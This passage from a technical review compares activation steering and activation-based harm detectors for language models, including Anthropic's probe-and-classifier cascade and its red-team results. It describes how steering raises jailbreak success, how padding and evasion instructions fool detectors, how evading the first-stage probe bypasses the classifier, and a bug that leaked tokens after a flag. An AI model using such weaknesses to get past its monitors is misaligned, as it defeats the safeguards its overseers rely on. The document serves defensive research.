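| ReFT-r1 | 89% | 48% | 58% | 51% | 94 | 32 |
| PartialOR | 93% | 100% | 54% | 47% | 94 | 30 |

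With PartialOR, the model answered every OR-Bench prompt and lost only one point on MMLU and 3 points of safety on plain requests, but its safety score under jailbreaks fell from 55 to 30. All five methods lowered that score by at least 19 points.

The other models followed the same pattern, though the fall was smaller. The table gives the range across the five methods:

| Model | PHTest answered: before | After | Safety, plain requests: before | After | Safety, jailbreaks: before | After |
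|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 88–94% | 97 | 87–98 | 55 | 25–36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 88–94% | 88 | 85–93 | 60 | 42–55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 84–100% | 95 | 87–96 | 92 | 77–84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% | 72–81% | 92 | 96 | 60 | 44–50 |

On Gemma, every method made the model safer on plain requests but less safe under jailbreaks. A developer who checked only plain requests would have concluded that steering improved both helpfulness and safety.

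### How well the models kept their general ability

Goyal and Daumé found no statistically significant loss on MMLU or GSM8K, except with SSV on Qwen, where MMLU fell by 29 points and GSM8K by 17. These results are far better than those from the clamp that O'Brien and colleagues applied to Phi-3 Mini, probably because the clamp changed the activation at every token, while the methods Goyal and Daumé tested changed it at only one position.

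However, the tests could have missed moderate losses. Each used 500 questions, so chance alone can produce a difference of about 6 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Llama's MMLU score fell by 7 points with DiffMean and 8 with SSV, so "no loss" is too strong a claim for those two results.

The unsteered scores were also low. Llama 3.1 8B got 45% on GSM8K, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured 78.9% for the same model, which suggests that the test set-up lowered its score. Gemma scored zero with and without steering because it ignored the required answer format, so its score could not show any loss from steering. Goyal and Daumé report that they still found little difference between the steered and unsteered versions when they marked answers more leniently.

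### Why the jailbreaks got through

Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations for each kind of prompt. Harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless prompts than plain harmful requests did. Steering the model to answer more harmless prompts therefore also makes it answer more disguised harmful ones. The plots show only two of the thousands of dimensions in an activation, so they support this explanation but don't prove it.

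A simplified example shows how a model can pass the test on plain requests and fail the one on jailbreaks. Suppose that a model refuses whenever an activation's position along a single refusal direction is above zero, and an engineer pushes every activation down by 3:

| Prompt | Position before | Position after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 10 | 7 | Still refused |
| Harmful request with a jailbreak | 2 | −1 | Now answered |
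| Harmless request that sounds harmful | 1 | −2 | Now answered |
| Ordinary request | −8 | −11 | Answered, as before |

If the engineer tunes the steering strength only on plain harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, a strength of 9 looks as good as 1.5. But at 9 the model no longer blocks the jailbreak, which it would still have blocked at 1.5.

The same geometry affects guardrails that steer towards refusal. If borderline harmless prompts and disguised harmful ones have similar activations, a constant steering vector towards or away from refusal shifts both, so the operator can reduce successful jailbreaks only by accepting more mistaken refusals.

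But SSV cut Llama 3.1 8B's answer rate on OR-Bench prompts by 21 points and its safety under jailbreaks by 19 points. Steering along a single direction could not make both worse, so refusal must involve more than one direction.

Including refusals of plain harmful requests in the vectors' training data did not prevent the loss of resistance to jailbreaks. When Goyal and Daumé repeated the experiment without those examples for the four methods that add a vector, resistance fell by similar amounts. They suggest that engineers could tune the steering on jailbreaks instead, but warn that this may not protect against new attacks.

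*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar result for steering meant only to make a model more useful, for instance better at following instructions. It found that such steering moves harmful prompts towards the harmless region and makes existing jailbreaks more effective, even when the steering vector comes entirely from harmless data.

### The same failure in other behaviours

Goyal and Daumé also steered models to answer from a supplied text rather than from memory, which is useful when the text is more up to date. Llama 3.1 8B gave the text's answer 35% of the time without steering and 52% to 57% with it. With no text supplied, accuracy barely changed under most methods. But steering also made the models more likely to use irrelevant texts, such as a sentence about the 1996 college basketball champions for a question about the 1994 champions. When given such texts, accuracy fell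 from 46% without steering to between 21% and 25% with it.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects across 18 datasets, which cover behaviours such as bias, flattery, political views and moral judgement. They summarise the changes in behaviours that the steering was not meant to affect as

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If three such scores change by −6, 0 and +2 points, the entanglement is about 3.7 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also removes the sign of each change, so the individual changes matter too.

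In their standard set-up, Siu and colleagues discarded any steering setting that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, but they still found substantial side effects with every method. Steering that suppressed refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%, and steering against hallucination shifted some models' political views to the left and others' to the right. They did not test steering towards refusal, because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse indiscriminately, so the side effects of a guardrail on these other behaviours remain largely unmeasured.

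### Methods that might avoid the trade-off

A push that depends on the activation could in principle separate harmless prompts from disguised harmful ones. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, train a small network to give each activation a number E, called its energy. E is high for mistaken refusals and for harmful answers, and low for helpful answers and correct refusals. While the model writes, they move each activation a little way downhill:

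h' = h − η∇E(h)

where ∇E(h) is the direction in which the energy rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered from 57.3% to 82.6%. MMLU stayed at 68.1%, and the share of harmful requests answered fell slightly, from 10.7% to 9.4%. AlphaSteer reached 77.3% on OR-Bench in the same comparison and lost 1.4 points on MMLU. Jiang and colleagues were testing their own method, and a good score on harmful requests cannot stand in for a jailbreak test.

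Further training is the other way to reduce over-refusal. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses activations to decide how to fine-tune a single layer, and reports less over-refusal with harmful requests still handled safely. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) instead trains on harmless prompts that resemble whatever sets off mistaken refusals. It reports much less over-refusal and a strong defence against jailbreaks, but it counts refusals by keyword, which can misjudge borderline answers. Goyal and Daumé did not include a fine-tuned model, so their results do not show whether training would have preserved jailbreak resistance any better than steering did.

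### What a test of a steering guardrail should measure

MMLU and a list of plainly harmful requests would have missed the main danger in Goyal and Daumé's experiments. A sound test of a steering guardrail would need at least the following measurements, all with the same steering settings and on prompts that played no part in choosing them:

- The share of harmful requests refused and the share of similar-sounding harmless requests answered. Some prompts should come from a different source than the examples used to build the vector.
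- General ability, including a test with long worked answers. Detecting a fall of 2 points takes about 4,800 questions if the steered and unsteered runs count as independent samples, and fewer if the tester compares them question by question. The unsteered score should also be close to what others have measured for that model.
- Resistance to jailbreaks before and after steering, including attacks over several turns and attacks designed against the steered model.
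- Changes in other behaviours, such as bias, hallucination and flattery, with each gain or loss reported separately.
- The share of answers that are broken text.
- Results for each language and each group of users whose ordinary work resembles misuse.
- The same scores for a cautious system prompt and for a random push of equal length.
- Agreement between the automatic judge and people on a sample of answers.

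Adding a basic jailbreak test takes little compute. Goyal and Daumé needed about 15 hours on an RTX 2080, an older consumer graphics card, for each combination of model and method, including training and all the evaluations.

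## Detectors built on sparse autoencoder features and named concepts

Clamping an SAE feature damaged Phi-3 Mini's arithmetic, but a detector that only reads the feature does not. A probe on raw activations also avoids this damage and is simpler to build, so SAE features are worth using only if they make a detector more accurate or easier for people to understand and adjust.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

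Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained detectors to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, 2024). They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. One linear probe read SAE features from the model's middle layer, and another read the raw activations there. The researchers trained both on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other sets, including one called "human".

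A prompt has many tokens, but a linear probe needs a single list of numbers. The researchers tried using only the last token's features, and also tried max-pooling, which takes the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the prompt:

pooled fᵢ = max over tokens t of fᵢ(t)

Max-pooling gave the probe about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and SAE features then matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the "human" set, the last token worked better than max-pooling, and in Claude 3 Sonnet raw activations slightly outperformed features. Bricken and colleagues suspect that max-pooling lets a probe overfit to quirks of synthetic prompts.

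SAE features did best on prompts in unfamiliar formats. The researchers translated one test set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encoded parts of it in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The feature probe had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw probe. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. This SAE was trained on data that was 90% biology, so the gain may depend on training an SAE for the subject.

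Inspecting the features also revealed a flaw in the training data. One feature, which responded to academic formatting instructions such as "use 2000 words and italics for headers", pushed the detector strongly towards classifying a prompt as harmless. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the detector classified nearly all of them as harmless. The raw probe failed in the same way, but inspecting the numbers it weighted most heavily had led the researchers only to phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", which rarely fooled either detector.

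### A comparison on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two answers, then fitted a linear probe to those features. They compared these SAE probes with a linear probe on raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

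Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each dataset by its score on separate validation data, so that test scores wouldn't influence the choice. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the test scores. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 datasets, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average AUC.

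They had expected SAE features to help more when the data were poor:

| Problem with the data | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from SAE probes |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No gain over a raw linear probe |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test prompts, some translated | SAE probes often did worse |

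One feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Bricken and colleagues' probe had performed well after translation, perhaps because it could use many features, some of which work across languages.

Kantamneni and colleagues also offer an explanation for Anthropic's better results. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the raw methods on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling raised this to 19.6%, but the raw methods were still reading only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled their raw activations too, which works poorly because a single number in an activation seldom means anything by itself. A better way to use every token is

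score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ)

where v is the probe's direction, hₜ is the activation at token t, and aₜ is a weight that the probe learns to compute from hₜ. The weights add up to 1, so the probe can concentrate on the tokens that matter. With this method among the rivals, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of datasets. The paper describes this comparison as covering 60 datasets, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so a few datasets more or less would change them noticeably.

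Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result for harmful intent in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. A linear probe on raw activations detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. Probes on a small number of SAE features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and the one with 113 datasets, so the two studies are not fully independent.

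### Personal data at Rakuten

The main evidence from a commercial product favours SAE features. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to filter personal data out of text handled by its AI agents before the text went to outside providers. Goodfire reports in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) that SAE probes trained on synthetic examples worked much better on real data than other probes, and that they also did best on noisy text and on languages other than English.

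Goodfire sells interpretability tools and built this system, so it has an interest in the result. It also reports that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than using a language model as a judge and perform comparably. A probe on raw activations would be at least as cheap, so the saving is a good reason to use a probe but not to prefer SAE features.

SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations on tasks such as detecting personal data and harmful intent, according to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell. The Rakuten result therefore seems to depend on circumstances, perhaps the need to train with synthetic data. But Bricken and colleagues also trained on synthetic prompts, and SAE features had no advantage on their "human" test set.

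### GAVEL: written rules over named elements

An SAE learns its features without labels, so an engineer has to search for useful ones afterwards. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a list of 23 concepts, called "cognitive elements", such as threatening someone, telling a person to click on something, or discussing tax. A detector checks the model's activations for each element, and written rules combine the results.

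To train the detector, the researchers first have GPT-4.1 write 300 short texts for each element. A text for threats might be "You will regret this unless you pay me." They then instruct the guarded model to think about making threats while it revises each text, and record the attention outputs from its middle and later layers. A small neural network learns from these outputs to estimate the probability that each element is present at each token. Running this network beside Mistral 7B adds 0.21 milliseconds to the model's usual 31.8 milliseconds per token.

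The rule for phishing is

create content AND (tell someone to click OR ask someone to provide something OR personal information)

Suppose a user asks for a text message that pretends to come from a bank. The first element appears as the model starts to write the message, and the second when it writes "tap the link to verify your account". The system records which elements have appeared in the conversation, so the rule fires when the second one appears. The operator can set the system to stop the model, substitute a prepared answer or steer the activations, though Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection. If a user asks how to reset a password, the answer may include where to click, but the model is not creating content, so the rule should not fire.

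Joining elements with AND reduces false alarms. If two element detectors each fire on 5% of harmless conversations, and their errors are independent, both fire on only 0.25%. But if each also misses 5% of harmful conversations, the rule misses nearly 10%. Using OR instead reduces misses but adds false alarms.

### GAVEL's false alarms

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. GPT-4.1 wrote the test conversations, among them 500 harmless ones on related subjects for each kind. The researchers also used two public sets of ordinary conversations, UltraChat and DialogueSum. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same model's activations to recognise each kind of misuse directly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones let through:

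| Mistral 7B | Balanced accuracy | FPR, related subjects | FPR, UltraChat | FPR, DialogueSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 96% | Under 1% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Direct classifier | 92% | 7% | 3% | 0% |

GAVEL was much better at distinguishing misuse from harmless conversations on related subjects, but it raised more false alarms on ordinary ones, possibly because its rules are too easy to satisfy. The phishing rule, for example, has no element for deception, so a shop's newsletter with the words "click here to see our sale" satisfies it. The elements also don't have to occur together, because the system normally keeps track of them across the whole conversation. A false-alarm rate of 8.8% is far too high for a guardrail that refuses on every flag.

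GAVEL's reported false positive rate for e-commerce scams also varies within the paper, from 0% in the main results to 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in a test of which activations to use. The paper does not explain the difference.

When told what to look for, GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL on plain conversations. It did far worse when an attacker padded the harmful text with irrelevant material, catching 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL caught 87%. But GPT-4 did better when the model writing the scam had instructions to avoid detection, catching 91% of tax scams to GAVEL's 71%. No attacker in these tests knew GAVEL's rules and tried to evade them.

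### What it takes to change a policy

GAVEL's rule for tax scams requires a threat and a mention of tax. Anyone who reads it can see that it would miss a scammer who promises a refund. An operator could change it to

taxation AND (threaten OR personal information)

without any training. The new rule might also flag an honest tax assistant that asks about someone's income, so the operator would still have to test it. A rule is easy to edit, but its effects on real conversations are no easier to predict than those of a probe's threshold.

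Adding a concept that is not among the 23 requires a few hundred new texts and retraining the detector. GAVEL's elements took about 6,900 short texts, compared with 9,000 full dialogues for the direct classifier. The savings should grow as operators write more rules with the same elements. GAVEL also needs some realistic examples to set its thresholds. Rozenfeld and colleagues used 50 misuse conversations for each category and 20 checked dialogues for each element.

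They provide a tool that uses language models to write the elements, rules and training texts. On samples from outside benchmarks, its detectors caught 76% of requests for phishing guidance and 91% to 98% of three other kinds of harmful text. Those tests did not measure false alarms. For the four kinds of misuse tested, elements trained in English worked about as well in Spanish and Mandarin.

### One direction per domain

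If a raw probe needs only a few hundred examples, GAVEL's savings matter less. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, a paper from the EACL conference, trained probes with 500 examples for each domain and 200 for each of 16 languages other than English. At every layer, they first compute

w = S⁻¹ (average unsafe activation − average safe activation)

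The matrix S measures how much activations vary among prompts of the same kind. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which those prompts differ a lot. An ordinary linear probe is then fitted at the layer where w best separates 100 validation prompts.

The title could suggest one direction for everything unsafe, but Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate one for each domain and language. Every linear probe reads a single direction, so the finding is really that a linear probe at one well-chosen layer is often enough. They report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (P) with the share of harmful prompts caught (R):

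F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Test | Probe on Llama 3.2 3B | Best ready-made guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Law | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Social media (three sets) | 0.79–0.83 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Attempts to override a model's instructions | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Subtle hate speech (ToxiGen) | 0.74 | 0.67 |

In the other languages, the same model's probes scored between about 0.75 in Arabic and 0.83 in German.

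The probes had an advantage because they were trained on examples from the same datasets as the tests, while the ready-made guardrails were not. Some of the tests also seem easy. In BERT, a small older language model, a probe on the vectors before the first layer had an AUC of 0.97 on education prompts and 0.98 on human resources prompts. At that stage the model has only looked up its input tokens, so vocabulary alone must separate most of those prompts. The ToxiGen score is less impressive than it looks, since flagging every prompt in a half-harmful set gives an F1 of 0.67.

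Ermellino and colleagues also claim to show that the direction influences the model's behaviour. They subtract it from the activations of unsafe prompts and find that the probe then classifies them as safe. But this follows from the probe's formula:

w · (h − αw/‖w‖) + b = (w · h + b) − α‖w‖

A large enough α must turn any score negative, whatever the model would have written. Testing the claim would require letting the model continue from the changed activations and checking whether its answers changed.

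### How much readability is worth

A readable detector helps only if its labels are right. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", which would have misled an auditor who trusted it. GAVEL's elements have definitions written in advance, and an operator can see which tokens triggered a rule. Mistakes in the rules are also easier to catch. For example, the paper gives two versions of its phishing rule, one about telling people to "provide" something and the other about telling them to "grant" it, and a careful reader can spot the mismatch.

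People can also inspect a raw probe, with more work. An SAE feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to a flaw in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. ChatGPT's samples tended to end in a full stop, while the human samples tended to end in a space. They then ran a raw probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. Bricken and colleagues did not try this kind of search on their raw probe, so their experiment may exaggerate how much harder raw probes are to audit.

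On present evidence, a raw probe is the better choice for a danger that changes little and has many labelled examples, such as help with bioweapons. SAE features can help engineers check the probe's training data. Written rules are more attractive for a company policy that changes often, if a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

A detector whose decisions people can fully follow may be hard to make as accurate as the best ones. Bricken and colleagues built small decision trees from SAE features that represent dangerous pathogens, airborne spread and keeping a pathogen alive. A person could follow each decision, but the trees were less accurate than the linear probes. Where probes on SAE features did worse than probes on raw activations, the researchers could close the gap by adding information from the SAE's reconstruction error.

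## Anthropic's probe and classifier cascade for Claude

Anthropic uses harm detectors mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The task suits a linear probe on raw activations, and in December 2025 the company ran one on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about one exchange in eighteen to a slower classifier, and the combined system added roughly 1% to the cost of running the model.

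### Two fine-tuned classifiers

The previous system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), read only text. It used two fine-tuned language models. One checked the prompt, and the other checked Claude's answer as it was written and could stop the answer at any token.

Anthropic trained both classifiers on synthetic examples based on a constitution, a list in plain English of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the list of allowed subjects included high-school chemistry and common medications. A language model wrote prompts and answers for each entry, and the researchers then created variations by translating, paraphrasing and adding known jailbreaks. To change the policy, Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that listing what is allowed was essential to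 limiting over-refusal.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. An improved pair of classifiers, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, raised the share of new jailbreaks refused from 14% to over 95%. It also raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

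### Looking for a cheaper first stage

Neither classifier in this design judged the prompt and answer together, so they could miss an answer that looks harmless by itself but harmful next to its prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks each new part of the answer in the context of the prompt. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often. However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model checked the answers.

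To save money, Cunningham and colleagues then built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first was about a third of the size of the second and screened everything, and only the roughly 10% of traffic that it flagged went to the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study from Anthropic, give the cost of such a cascade as

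cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so a cheaper first stage would save much more than a cheaper second one.

The earlier study had already tried probes in this role, and on prompts about biological weapons its best linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. A probe applied to the average activation over the whole prompt did worse than every classifier tested, because a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average in a long prompt. The study tested only stored prompts, and nobody had tried to attack the probes.

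### The path of a request

In the final system, a linear probe reads Claude's activations at every layer and updates a score as each token arrives. If the score stays below a threshold, the user gets Claude's answer and no other detector runs. If the score goes above it, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for this task. The final score is then

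z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Each z is a logit, the number that a sigmoid function would turn into a probability. A positive logit means a probability above 0.5. If the final score is too high, the system blocks the exchange.

Anthropic has not published the thresholds, but suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the final score is 0.65 and the answer stops. The classifier can outweigh the probe only with a strongly negative score.

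Cunningham and colleagues tested this system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it processed real traffic without affecting what users saw. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, which would be refused in live use. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what it received, so the probe can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals.

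*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, notes that Google DeepMind independently arrived at a very similar design.

### Smoothing the score

The probe joins the activations from all layers at token t into one long list, ψₜ, and computes

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, ψₜ contains 188,416 numbers, and W has a weight for each.

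A harmless text may contain a single token that happens to score very high, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt the answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose that one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2. The 8 alone would give a probability of 0.9997, but the average over all 16 tokens is −1.4, which gives 0.20. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2, which gives 0.88. The probe thus needs sustained evidence of harm. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well, presumably because a short window lets isolated spikes through and a long one dilutes brief harmful passages.

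In live use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average,

sₜ = a zₜ + (1 − a) sₜ₋₁

where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This gives recent tokens more weight and requires the system to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

### Why a harmless opening must score as harmless

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Two conversations might begin with the same question about how vaccines work, after which one continues as a biology lesson and the other turns into a request for help with a weapon. The shared opening has the label "harmless" in the first conversation and "harmful" in the second. If every token counts equally in training, the probe minimizes its loss on the opening by giving it a 0.5 probability of being harmful. In use, it would then give that same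 score to every student who asks the question.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to tokens with high scores:

loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction and equals −log p if y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if y is 0. The temperature τ controls how much more weight high scores get than low ones, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

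The table applies this to a harmful exchange, simplified to one token from its harmless opening and one from its harmful passage:

| Token | Smoothed score | Loss | Contribution with equal weights | Contribution with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless opening | −4 | 4.02 | 2.01 | 0.004 |
| Harmful passage | 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.049 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from the opening when the weights are equal, so training would raise the opening's score. Softmax weights make the opening contribute very little to the loss, so its score can stay low.

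The same weights also penalize false alarms. If the exchange had been harmless, the token with a score of 3 would have a loss of 3.05 and more than 99.9% of the weight, so training would push that score down hard. This suits a detector that can stop an answer at any token, because one false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

On a set of stored jailbreaks, attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained with neither smoothing nor softmax weights, and least often against one trained with both. The combination also beat a method from Sharma and colleagues that uses the highest probability reached so far in the exchange. That method can be hard to train because only the highest-scoring token provides a training signal. The probe that read all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers let through more.

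### 377 thousand operations against 8 billion

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number that it reads. Using the dimensions that Cunningham and colleagues give for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the cost per token is

2 × 46 layers × 4,096 numbers ≈ 377,000 operations

A separate language model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so a small classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe uses.

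During training, the researchers found that moving saved activations in and out of memory took longer than running the model again to recompute them.

The probe needs almost no compute, so the cascade uses about 5.5% as much compute as running the external classifier on everything. The cascade with two external classifiers used 43%, so the probe cut compute about eightfold.

### Two detectors that make different mistakes

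Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with the two external classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges, written by red-teamers whose work was not used in training. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller external classifier and almost matched the larger one, the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5.

Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the two external classifiers' scores, which takes more compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set itself, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

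The benefit of averaging depends on how often two detectors are wrong about the same exchanges. If their errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = variance of one detector's error × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging reduces the variance by only 5% when ρ is 0.9, but by 35% when ρ is 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of detectors ranked the same exchanges from least to most suspicious. The rankings from the probe and the larger classifier were less similar than those from the two external classifiers, even though all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data.

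A plausible reason is that both external classifiers are small language models that must process the text from scratch, while the probe uses what Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, has already computed about the conversation. The probe may therefore detect a hidden meaning that a small model misses. The fine-tuned classifier can learn distinctions that the probe, a single weighted sum, cannot express. The measured rankings are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

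The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifier did. Both detectors refused the same share of ordinary WildChat conversations, so testing on those alone would have missed the difference. The second stage should clear many of these mistakes, but not all. In the earlier example with a threshold of zero, a scientific request with a probe score of 6 would need a classifier score below −7.3 to get through. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how often the complete system refuses scientists, which would be the best measure of how much it hinders them.

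### Four systems compared

The table gives each system's cost relative to the pair of separate classifiers, which the researchers rebuilt for this comparison:

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
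| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. The probe accounts for only part of this saving, because newer classifier models and more efficient software had already reduced compute use considerably before the researchers added it.

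The final system uses the least compute of the four, but it refuses slightly more than the two before it. It would refuse about 500 exchanges per million, compared with 380 for the single exchange classifier and 360 for the cascade of external classifiers. The higher rate may partly reflect the probe's mistakes on science. But changes in traffic could also account for a difference this small, because the figures for the three earlier systems come from the first week after each went live, while the final system's figure comes from a month of shadow deployment on a different model.

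Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. The drop from the rebuilt version in the table is only about 32%. Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the number of harmless queries refused should be lower.

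The system only reads activations, so it can lower Claude's average performance on such traffic by at most 0.05 percentage points, though the drop may be much larger for biologists.

### One vulnerability in 1,736 hours

The red-teamers tried to find a single method that would get Claude to answer eight questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for success. Language models graded the answers, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. A method that worked on at least six questions was a high-risk vulnerability, and one that worked on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

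Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system. The vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

One discovered vulnerability is too little data to establish that the final system is safer than its predecessors. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade of external classifiers, and attempts were independent, red-teamers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%. Even at the rate for the original pair of classifiers, that chance would be about 12%. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. The evidence supports only the conclusion that replacing the first external classifier with a probe saved a lot of money without an obvious loss of protection.

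Participants in a reward programme can miss attacks. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of external classifiers, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Exchanges that score low on the probe never reach the second-stage classifier, so an attacker who can reliably evade the probe doesn't have to evade the classifier.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had raised the possibility that a probe would be easier to defeat because it depends on the model under attack. The red-teaming tested the whole system, so it does not settle how robust the probe is by itself.

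Software errors can also defeat a good detector. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak depended on this bug.

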